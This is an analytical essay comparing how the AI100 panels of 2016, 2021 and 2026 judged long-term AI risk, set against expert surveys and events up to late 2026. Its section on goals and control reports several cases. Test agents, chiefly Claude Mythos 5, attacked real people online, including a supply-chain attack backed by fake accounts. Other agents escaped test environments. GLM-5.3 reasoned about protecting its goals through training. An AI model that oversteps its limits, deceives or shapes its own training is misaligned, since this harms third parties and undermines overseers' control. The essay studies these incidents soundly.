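An agreed text has advantages over a survey. Panel members spend about a year on a report and must defend their views to colleagues who disagree, while the 2016 survey took twelve minutes. Survey respondents can also give a precise number when they have barely thought about the question. AI100 could have had the benefits of both methods by polling panel members anonymously after their discussions and printing the range of answers beside the text.

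### Expert opinion in 2025 and 2026

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025. More recent evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause different degrees of harm by late 2030.

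If organisations and governments simply continued their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within those five years. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and the ability to spread copies of itself. Competition between developers or states was at 16.6 per cent. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent:

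- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the concentration of power

The Delphi study's period ends in the same year as the 2016 AI100 report's, but their judgements are not directly comparable because the study's definition of "catastrophic" includes harms far smaller than a threat to humankind. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005 without threatening human survival. An expert could therefore give a high probability to catastrophe from AI while agreeing with the 2016 panel about human survival.

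The percentages are also means, so a minority of very worried experts can raise them, as in the example of the seventeen. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief and warn that slightly different definitions of the levels of harm could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line. The 18 risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities together would be wrong.

Even with those reservations, the experts' priorities differ from those of the second AI100 panel, which gave most of its chapter on dangers to biased or unreliable decisions about people. The five risks the Delphi experts rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Only the last has its own section in the 2021 chapter. But the two groups answered somewhat different questions. The Standing Committee had asked the panel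 for the most pressing dangers, while the Delphi experts rated risks by severity, which favours rare disasters over common injustices.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the panel, which includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public for their views.

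Wording has also caused problems in the reporting of expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that experts gave a 23 per cent chance to rapid progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this presentation of the answers, because the question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest to reality. Expecting 23 per cent of the panel to choose it is not the same as giving it a 23 per cent chance of happening. The institute corrected its report.

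In June 2026, the institute published a new round of forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It had asked the panel about the arrival of general AI and AI's overall effect on human society, and for the first time it repeated a question from its first survey, in summer 2025. Asking the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds, which AI100's panels and Grace's changing samples cannot show.

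The record so far of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel suggests that its typical member underestimates the pace of AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best AI systems would solve 14 per cent of the hardest problems on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one recent set of those problems. The median expert had expected that score to take about five years, though later sets may be harder. An expert who underestimates the pace this much, and who thinks AI is dangerous only once it becomes very capable, will expect the danger too late.

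## How have the two reports' judgements held up?

Seven of the panels' claims are specific enough to compare with events up to December 2026. The first report covers the years to 2030, so some of its forecasts have four years left. Others have no date beyond a word such as "soon", and it is fair to judge those by whether they would have prepared a reader for what followed.

| Claim | Time limit | By December 2026 | Verdict |
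|---|---|---|---|
| Each application needs years of specialised work (2016) | None, a description of 2016 | One model does many jobs from written instructions | True then, since overtaken |
| No general-purpose AI is in sight (2016) | None, in a report on life to 2030 | General-purpose tools are in everyday use | Wrong |
| Machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely soon (2016) | "near future" | Agents pursue goals people set, with a few hints of more | Held, but less secure |
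| Self-driving transport will soon be commonplace (2016) | "soon" | Driverless taxis in some cities | Too optimistic |
| Fear would slow AI or drive it underground (2016) | None | Warnings and a boom at the same time | No support so far |
| Losing control becomes more worrying as AI grows more capable (2021) | None | Several models broke out of the limits of their tests | Borne out |
| Fully general AI is still far off (2021) | None | Much closer than the panel implied | Too cautious |

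### Specialised systems and general AI

In 2016, a firm that wanted software to sort customer complaints had to collect thousands of examples, label them by hand and train a model that could do nothing else. The first panel had systems like this in mind when it wrote that each application took years of research. Developers now train one large model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. Most of the expense comes before anyone has chosen an application. A firm can then describe the job in a paragraph of English and try out the result the same afternoon.

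The panel described its own time correctly. But it also based its recommendation of separate rules for separate industries on that description, which was out of date about halfway through the period the report covers.

Putting a general model to use can still take years. A hospital, for example, has to connect it to patient records, check its mistakes and retrain staff. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist on the 2016 panel, says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice* (2026) that he has never seen "such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground".

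The forecasts about general AI did worse. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months after the second panel called fully general systems "still far" away. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford computer scientist who chaired the third panel, said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). A general-purpose tool is not necessarily a general AI. Whether the best models of late 2026 qualify depends on which tasks count and how reliable the work must be, but anyone who had planned on general AI being far away would have been unprepared for these models.

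The second panel's reasons for its forecast can be checked separately from the forecast itself. The panel thought machines might never acquire common sense without closer contact with the physical world. Language models have since learned a great deal about everyday causes and effects from text and pictures, without having bodies. The panel also suggested that deep learning's dominance might be ending. Instead, developers made the next five years of progress using the transformer, a deep-learning design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017.

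The panel's list of promising developments has held up much better. One was that systems could learn from raw data by predicting missing words, which is close to how developers train today's models. The panel had noticed the right technique but misjudged how much progress it would lead to, calling it one of "only early steps".

A defender of the panel could point to the economy. According to Constantin, the third panel finds no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and writes that "AI is not yet paying its way". If machines could already do most intellectual work, one might expect these figures to show it. Brynjolfsson's gap is one explanation for why they don't. Firms reorganise slowly, so the figures may reflect how far firms have adopted AI more than what it can do.

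### Self-driving cars

The 2016 panel's forecast for transport, by contrast, overestimated progress. The panel expected autonomous vehicles to be commonplace soon and to give most people their first experience of AI in physical form. People in several American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco, can now hail a driverless taxi, but almost everyone else still relies on human drivers. The 2021 annotators had already called one of the panel's predictions about these cars too optimistic. A weaker version, that driverless cars will be a common sight in large North American cities by 2030, could still come true.

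The panel expected too much of self-driving cars and too little of general-purpose software, probably because the two face different standards. A car that handles 99 per cent of junctions correctly is unfit for the road, and its makers may spend a decade on the rare cases. But a program that drafts 99 good paragraphs out of a hundred is useful at once, because somebody can read the draft and delete the bad one. The panel had good evidence about cars and robots, whose mistakes can do serious harm, but that evidence was a poor guide to software that people could correct as they used it.

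Someone who judged the pace of AI by self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners would have concluded that there was plenty of time to address its risks.

### Fear

The 2016 panel warned of what would happen if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion. That hasn't happened, so it isn't certain that the panel was right. Still, the public has been far more alarmed about AI in the past few years than it was in 2016, so those years offer a partial test.

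Much of the alarm comes from the industry itself. In *AI’s existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) note that AI companies warn of the existential risks of their own technology, and argue that the public should demand more from those companies than promises of economic growth. Despite these warnings, corporate investment in AI more than doubled worldwide in 2025, and generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

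There is hostility too. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November 2026. That may slow construction in some places, although voters may have been worried about electricity bills or water rather than afraid of AI.

Safety research has not suffered either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), produced by an international group of contributors, has a separate section on assessing the risk of losing control, which neither AI100 report had. Companies do keep some of their strongest models private for a time, which resembles going underground. But they have commercial and security reasons for doing so, and no one has shown that public suspicion is the cause.

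### Goals and control

The 2016 panel's statement about machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" treats persistence and ownership of a goal as one property, but they have since proved separable. Software agents now persist for hours or longer on a goal that a person has given them, making plans and trying again when a step fails. Ownership would mean that a machine keeps pursuing an aim nobody gave it, and there is no public evidence of a machine that does this in a stable way. Events in 2026 show that persistence alone can cause trouble, and they are also the best test of the 2021 panel's sentence about losing control.

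The most closely studied case began during a routine test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, of how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left the internet connection on and switched some safety filters off to see the models' full abilities. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

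Most of those runs involved one model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of the model's 43, or 21 per cent. If both counts cover the same test, the other models had one such run in 79.

In the most serious case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

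In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation to find out why the model had done this. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less common. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

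These findings bear on the dispute between Rodney Brooks and Stuart Russell over whether a program clever enough to do serious damage could understand the harm and still cause it. On a small scale, Mythos 5 did something close to what Russell described. When asked, it could show that it understood the harm, but that understanding did not govern its actions. The match isn't exact, because the model often reasoned its way to the conclusion that no real people were involved, a more human kind of failure than Brooks or Russell had in mind.

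In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 was trying to get the data it had been told to get, and the harm came from how it did so. The incident therefore does not show a machine with aims of its own. It is a case of a misspecified objective, because the task specified what to get without ruling out every bad way of getting it. It was also far from a permanent loss of control, since staff shut the activity down. Their response time of an hour, though, is measured from discovery, not from the agents' first unsanctioned step. The 21 per cent rate comes from one deliberately permissive test, so it cannot be applied to ordinary use.

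Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their outputs also described the situation as a test more often, so the improvement may be general or may be limited to situations the models identify as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to treat the situation as simulated.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from the test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) recount the breach in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* and take it as a sign that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it.

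Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. This makes their behaviour much more excusable than that of Mythos 5 in the British test.

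Anthropic's search for these incidents also gives some idea of how common they are. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth was in a set that this scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no other case as severe. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where a model could not reach the internet, so dividing four by 481 million does not give a failure rate. Anthropic also relied on one of its own models for the review.

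OpenAI had a further lapse in September. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

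The pause is evidence both for and against concern about loss of control. A leading developer failed to contain an unreleased model. It then stopped work on its best models for eleven days and resumed with tighter rules. People could therefore still stop and correct the system, which they could not do after a loss of control. However, a 35-second switch is of little use unless somebody notices in time that it is needed.

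The finding closest to a machine having goals of its own comes from Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model that has learned this about itself could, in principle, choose its answers during training to influence how it will behave later. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) reports that the model occasionally reasons this way without being prompted to. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could equally preserve bad ones.

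This happened only occasionally, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour. Apollo found one component of a machine with a settled purpose that it defends, but not the complete machine. It found this component in a commercial product, ten years after the first panel had judged such a machine unlikely in the near future. The panel was right if "near" meant five years. If it meant the period to 2030, the forecast has held so far but looks much less likely to last than it did.

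The second panel's sentence on control, which tied the worry to growing capability, has held up better than anything else either panel wrote about long-term risk. A 2016 model with an open internet connection could not have written a plausible contribution to a software project, let alone invented people to argue for it. The sentence was cautious and would have been hard to refute. It still identified the right concern, but the panel gave readers little reason to attend to it.

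### No catastrophe so far

AI has not caused a catastrophe that threatens human survival, and the 2016 panel's most quoted sentence is correct so far. That doesn't mean the people who worried were wrong, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that in 2016 one person put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 1 per cent, and another put it at 0.01 per cent. A bystander thought them equally likely to be right. Ten quiet years then pass. The first person had given those quiet years a probability of 99 per cent and the second 99.99 per cent, so the bystander's confidence in the first person should fall from 50 per cent to

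0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.9999) ≈ 49.75 per cent.

A decade without disaster has changed the bystander's estimate by a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the researchers who worried in 2016 expected the danger to come well after 2026, so the lack of a disaster so far is hardly evidence against their view.

People can learn more from smaller events, provided the two sides expected different things. Suppose the worried person had given a 50 per cent chance to models attacking strangers' computers during tests by 2026, and the unworried one 10 per cent. When it happens, the bystander should raise the probability they give the worried view from 50 to 83 per cent. These numbers are invented. The two camps seldom wrote down such forecasts in advance, so each is free to say afterwards that it had expected the incidents of 2026.

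Sceptics have some grounds for saying so. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and still count as "normal" in their sense. Anyone who shares this view can read the summer's incidents as accidents with a powerful new tool. On this reading, testers left a connection open or set it up wrongly, the tool did damage or nearly did, and the institutions investigated and tightened their procedures, just as a long series of such corrections made aviation safe.

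The comparison works as long as people can learn from each failure. The argument for worrying about existential risk has always been that people might not recover from the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system. Nothing that happened in 2026 settles whether anyone will build such a system, but the incidents do remove one reason for dismissing the question, which was that it was only a subject for films.

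### The third panel

AI100's third report came out on 10 November 2026. Wooldridge's panel had twelve members, five fewer than each earlier panel. According to Constantin, they included Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, along with Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh, who had also served on the second panel. Three others, Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan, work in Germany, according to idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026). The panel answered the twelve standing questions again and added two longer studies.

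According to Smith, the third panel's tenth takeaway includes the statement that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". This reverses the tone of two earlier statements by people involved in AI100. Michael Littman called the idea of superintelligent machines destroying humanity pure science fiction in 2015, six years before his own panel reported, and Grosz and Stone put general-purpose AI in the same category in 2018.

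How much of the substance it has reversed is harder to say, because the takeaway does not specify the risks and "emerging" is weaker than "present". None of the twelve takeaways names extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. The sixth comes nearest, describing cybersecurity as a major area for the abuse of AI and a possible area in which "powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". Abuse requires a person with bad intentions, but the second phrase also allows for harm without one, which nearly happened in the British test.

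The other dangers among the takeaways also differ from those of 2021. Military AI, which the first panel left out and the second treated mainly in a case study, has become "a transformative force in active conflicts". Because of fabricated pictures, audio and video, people can no longer assume that a recording is trustworthy evidence. Bias and discrimination, which took up most of the second panel's chapter on dangers, are not named, but they are presumably among the "existing ethical concerns" that, according to the tenth takeaway, need ever more attention. The panel put the new and old risks together in one sentence of that takeaway and did not rank them.

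The third panel shares the second panel's objection to fatalism and puts it in much the same terms. In a *Financial Times* article summarised by Stanford HAI, it argues that society should treat the deployment of AI as a collective choice and not as a technological inevitability.

The third panel judges its predecessors' foresight bluntly but in general terms, saying in its twelfth takeaway that few people had predicted where AI would be today, even five years ago. Wooldridge returned to the 2021 panel's predictions in a lecture at Stanford on 18 November, and the university had announced that he would ask why "the field's own insiders" underestimated how far scaling would go. Scaling means training the same kind of model with ever more data and computing power.

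Part of the answer may lie in what the insiders could measure. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), published twenty months before the second AI100 report, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's errors shrink in a regular way as developers add computing power. They measured error by the *loss*, which is high when a model predicts text badly. To a good approximation,

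L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is the loss and C is the amount of computing. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A thousand times the computing brings it down to about 0.71 of its original value.

Anyone could have extended that curve in 2021, but nobody could tell from it which abilities a model with a lower loss would have. A 29 per cent drop in loss does not sound like enough to turn a program that finishes sentences into one that writes working software. An expert could therefore accept the curve and still think, as the second panel did, that common sense would need a quite different idea. This is a conjecture about the panel's reasoning, but it is consistent with the report, in which the panel noted the technique and doubted where it would lead.

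### Is scaling running out?

In its own forecast on the same subject, the third panel wrote that scaling is running into shortages of data and computing, which is shifting the frontier towards models that spend longer reasoning about each question. According to Constantin, the argument is that developers are short of new, high-quality text, frontier models cost too much to train, and the next phase will depend on smarter algorithms and smaller models.

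Twelve days later, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a record of how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's figures that the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

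Under the usual scaling laws, progress should have slowed. By Kaplan's formula, three successive tenfold increases in computing reduce a loss of 1 to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71, so each increase lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before. To speed up sevenfold despite these diminishing returns, a developer needs either an extraordinary amount of extra computing or much better methods.

If better methods are the reason, the panel was half right. It had said that the next advances would come from smarter algorithms, and a laboratory can learn to get more from each unit of data and computing even when both are scarce. But the panel also suggested that pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, would yield little more improvement and that progress would move elsewhere. That now looks doubtful. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in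 pretraining as soon as 2027.

The data come from a single company and a single kind of text, and a lower loss on code does not translate into any particular new ability, as the insiders of 2021 found out. They still warn against basing a view of long-term risk on the hope that progress will soon level off. The third panel protected itself better than its predecessors did by writing, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." On pretraining, the report was out of date in less than two weeks.

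## What best explains the difference: the members, the mandate, the drafting or the times?

The 2016 and 2021 AI100 panels had different members, mandates and ways of writing, and they worked five years apart. Because all four changed together, comparing the two reports cannot separate their effects. Other expert panels help separate them, because one worked in the same months as the first AI100 panel under a different mandate, and another had several of the same members years later.

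The reports differ in several ways, and these differences may not all have the same cause. The 2021 panel did not repeat the claim about superhuman robots, added a sentence about losing control of AI, and gave most of its chapter on dangers to biased or unreliable decisions about people.

### The mandate

The panels' mandates fit what the 2021 panel wrote better than what the 2016 panel wrote. The Standing Committee asked the 2021 panel to name dangers, and it named some. The 2016 panel's mandate gave it no reason to discuss the years after 2030, and it wrote very little about advanced AI, but the panel still gave a judgment on the subject without being asked.

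The 2016 panel also looked well past 2030 in its section on employment. It wrote that a majority of citizens might eventually find their labour worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living. It discussed a guaranteed basic income and suggested that our artificially intelligent "children" should perhaps support us, as children in traditional societies support their ageing parents. The panel thought it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the wealth that AI creates.

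Stuart Russell argued that the problem of controlling AI could be decades away and still deserve attention now. The 2016 panel accepted this reasoning about incomes but did not consider it for control. The 2030 limit therefore can't be the whole reason for the near-silence on long-term risk, since the panel ignored the limit when its members had something to say.

A White House report shows what a wider mandate allowed. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* came out in October 2016, six weeks after the AI100 report. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, wrote it after holding five public workshops and inviting written comments. The committee did not limit itself to a particular year or place.

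The White House committee described the fear that machines might improve themselves until people lost control of their future or died out. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. It nevertheless agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that superintelligence should have little influence on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on more advanced ones. The committee also wanted officials to watch for milestones that would show general AI getting closer.

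One weakness of this argument is that some precautions, such as working out how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, are worth much more if the fears are justified. But readers can at least find the argument and disagree with it, which they can't do with the AI100 panel's few sentences. The White House committee was barely more worried than the AI100 panel, yet it treated the subject seriously in about a page. Enough was therefore known in 2016 to give a reasoned answer.

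The wider mandate is one likely cause of the difference. Another is that the committee was advising a government, which needs reasons to act or not to act.

A mandate to study risk has a stronger effect. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a series of reports on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, chairs the work. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), in February 2026. Each edition has a section on loss of control, a subject that writers with that assignment could hardly have left out.

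The 2021 AI100 panel had to write about the "most pressing" dangers of AI, and it could have answered with bias, disinformation and medical errors alone. It also wrote about control and weapons, but immediately added that there were "many other important and subtler dangers at present". The mandate therefore explains why there was a place for a sentence on control, and probably why it was so short, but not why the panel chose to write one.

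### The members

The 2021 panel had more lawyers and social scientists than the 2016 panel and, as might be expected, wrote more about courts, employers and hospitals. The two 2019 workshops had already pointed toward these subjects, so membership is not the only possible reason.

The change in membership is harder to connect to the sentence on control. Both panels had members who had publicly doubted the danger of superintelligence, including Brooks and Etzioni on the first and Littman, Mitchell and Walsh on the second. If sceptics kept the subject out in 2016, they should have been able to do so again in 2021. ActuIA, a French publication on AI, also quotes Etzioni praising the 2021 report for avoiding sensationalism, so he evidently did not think the new panel had sided with those who fear superintelligence.

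A panel's balance between disciplines may matter less than whether it has a specialist in a particular subject. The 2016 panel included an economist, Erik Brynjolfsson, who had thought for years about the distant future of work, and its report has a long-range passage on jobs. Two of the passage's footnotes cite his work, including a book in which he and Andrew McAfee had given two chapters to policies for a world with less need for human labour. The panel had no comparable specialist on the control of advanced AI.

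By 2021 the panel included Hadfield, who had worked on misspecified objectives and may have proposed or helped write the sentences on control and objectives. But several of her colleagues also knew the subject. Mitchell had reviewed and rejected Russell's arguments, and Littman was an expert on reinforcement learning, where badly chosen rewards cause the most obvious trouble. The panel could have written the two sentences even if none of its members had been persuaded by Russell's arguments.

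If Russell had joined the 2016 panel, its most famous sentence, that AI was not an imminent threat, would probably have survived. When the report came out, he said by email that he agreed with that assertion, though he questioned whether the report's outlook was too rosy, according to an article reposted by gotcha!. In the same article, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, called the report's claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible "controversial". With Russell on the panel, that half-sentence would probably have been cut, since he later attacked it in print and one determined member can block a text that everyone has to sign.

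The choice of members could thus have changed the 2016 report a good deal without changing its main conclusion. AAAI provided a partial test of whether the same sceptics would write differently under other conditions.

In March 2025 Francesca Rossi, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published the report of a new presidential panel on the future of AI research. Russell was a member, as were Brooks, Etzioni, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe from the first AI100 panel. The report has seventeen chapters, including one on general AI and another on ethics and safety, and a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Most also wanted to put acceptable risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of general AI, but 70 per cent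 opposed halting research on it until full safety and control mechanisms existed.

These answers do not suggest a field in panic. Still, the AAAI panel covered general AI and its safety more fully than the 2016 AI100 report had, with chapters, a survey and an open discussion of disagreement. Some of its members had also signed the 2016 report, which counts against membership as the main cause of the difference. However, the AAAI panel also included Russell, had a different task and had more than eight further years of progress to consider.

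### The drafting

The 2016 panel wrote one continuous report about city life, a format that encourages a consistent tone, and its opening pages are confident. The 2021 panel answered fourteen questions separately, which let it describe general AI as far off in one chapter and losing control as more worrying in another without having to reconcile the two.

The way a panel reaches agreement may also affect which sentences end up in its report. Suppose each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a sentence strongly enough to block it.

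- **Seventeen members examine it closely.** The chance that nobody objects is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent.
- **Only the three members drafting that chapter examine it closely.** The chance is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent.
- **Seventeen members examine a vaguer version that each has only a 1 per cent chance of opposing.** The chance is 0.99¹⁷, or about 84 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and AI100 has not said how closely members read one another's chapters. But the calculation suggests two ways a sentence on control could have entered the 2021 report. A few interested members could have written it while the rest concentrated on other chapters, or the whole panel could have accepted it because it was too general to oppose. The sentence gives no probability, date or example, which fits the second explanation especially well.

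By the same reasoning, the claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible should have been among the first cut in 2016. It was bold and easy to dispute, and it appeared in the overview, where every member was likely to see it. Perhaps the members all agreed with it, or they may have read it as a remark about films. Consensus removes only the claims that someone contests, so it gives little protection on a subject in which no member specialises.

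The International AI Safety Reports used a different drafting process. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. The panel gave only technical feedback, so the governments that had asked for the report could not negotiate its findings line by line.

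The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that existing general-purpose AI lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, a finding the 2016 AI100 panel could have accepted. It added that experts disagreed greatly about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk, unlikely but serious enough to need attention. The 2026 edition also found that existing systems could not cause loss of control, but noted that they were improving at relevant abilities such as working autonomously. It reported that experts still disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

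The 2016 AI100 panel and Bengio's group both examined the AI systems of their time and found no immediate danger of this kind. The panel then dismissed the idea of superhuman robots, while Bengio's group described a range of expert opinion. Readers come away with very different impressions, which the panel could have prevented by adding one sentence about the range of expert opinion in 2016.

This is good evidence that drafting affects tone, but weaker evidence that it affects the choice of subject. Bengio's writers had a mandate to examine risks, whereas the 2016 panel would first have had to decide that disagreement about the distant future belonged in a report on North American cities. Answering each question separately did not guarantee a full treatment either, since the 2021 panel wrote a chapter on dangers and still left the disagreement out.

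### The times

Between the two AI100 reports, misspecified objectives went from being mainly a thought experiment to a problem researchers could demonstrate on a computer.

The change was already starting as the first panel finished its work. In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess and could collect it by switching off its camera. It lists five practical problems, including harmful side effects and the difficulty of supervising a system when people can check only a little of what it does.

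That December, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the way. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Although it crashed into other boats and caught fire, it scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried one remedy. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which came closer to what they wanted. A program used the answers to estimate the goal, and the robot practised against that estimate. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Nobody had to write down what a good backflip was, so this is a simple example of what the 2021 AI100 panel meant by making systems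 less reliant on explicit objectives.

Russell's research centre was new in 2016. According to the article that gotcha! reposted, he announced it the same week the AI100 report came out. By 2021 the second panel could cite the centre's progress report and comment on his book *Human Compatible*. No panel could have written those passages in similar form in 2016, whoever its members were.

In the chapter on dangers, the influence of GPT-3 appears in the section on disinformation. OpenAI introduced this language model in mid-2020. It had 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and could attempt a new task after seeing an instruction and a few examples. The AI100 panel cited *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 Georgetown University study that tested how well GPT-3 could write misleading propaganda. The panel therefore had evidence about the most general AI system of its day, and used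 it to support a warning about people spreading lies. The passage on control cites neither GPT-3 nor any other system.

This suggests that the times affected both parts of the chapter, and the footnotes support that. Nine of the eighteen contain a date, and all nine cite works published after the first AI100 report. They include Safiya Noble's book on biased search engines, a study of predictive policing and the news story about racial bias in the Optum program, as well as the two sources on control and objectives. Research on both present harms and alignment had grown, so even the first panel's members would probably have written more about bias in 2021 than in 2016.

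Footnotes can mislead, because authors like recent sources, especially when asked to report what has changed. A 2020 book may have supplied the wording for a worry that a panel member had held since 2014. Opinion surveys also give little sign that researchers as a whole became more afraid of extinction over these years, though they did become keener on safety research. The times explain what the 2021 panel wrote much better if its members had become more familiar with the problem of control, rather than more afraid. They had learned that it was a technical problem with its own literature, and many could accept that without believing a catastrophe was likely.

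The times cannot explain why the 2016 panel wrote so little about long-term risk, because the White House committee was writing in the same months. GeekWire introduced the AI100 verdict by contrasting it with warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The panel chose to answer this public argument in a few lines.

### Weighing the explanations

A good test would change one condition and keep the other three the same. None of the available comparisons comes close.

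| Reports compared | Mandate | Members | Way of writing | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 2016 and White House 2016 | Different | Different | Different | Six weeks |
| AI100 2016 and AAAI 2025 | Different | At least four in common | Chapters and a survey in 2025 | More than eight years |
| AI100 2016 and AI100 2021 | Different | One in common | One narrative, then separate answers | Five years |
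| AI100 2021 and AI100 2026 | Same twelve standing questions | At least one in common | Separate answers in both | Five years |

The comparison with the White House comes closest to controlling for time. It shows that a fuller treatment of long-term risk was possible in 2016, so the likely reasons for the AI100 panel's brevity are its mandate, members and drafting. The comparison with AAAI makes it hard to attribute that brevity to particular sceptics.

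The most likely explanation combines all four causes. The 2015 charge made long-term risk a side issue, and without a specialist in the subject, the panel gave it only a few sentences, meant to correct newspaper coverage. The report's structure did not require the panel to defend them. By 2021, alignment was a recognised field of research, and the panel could mention it in answering a question about dangers. The mention stayed short because the word "pressing", the two workshops and the larger number of social scientists all favoured a focus on present harms.

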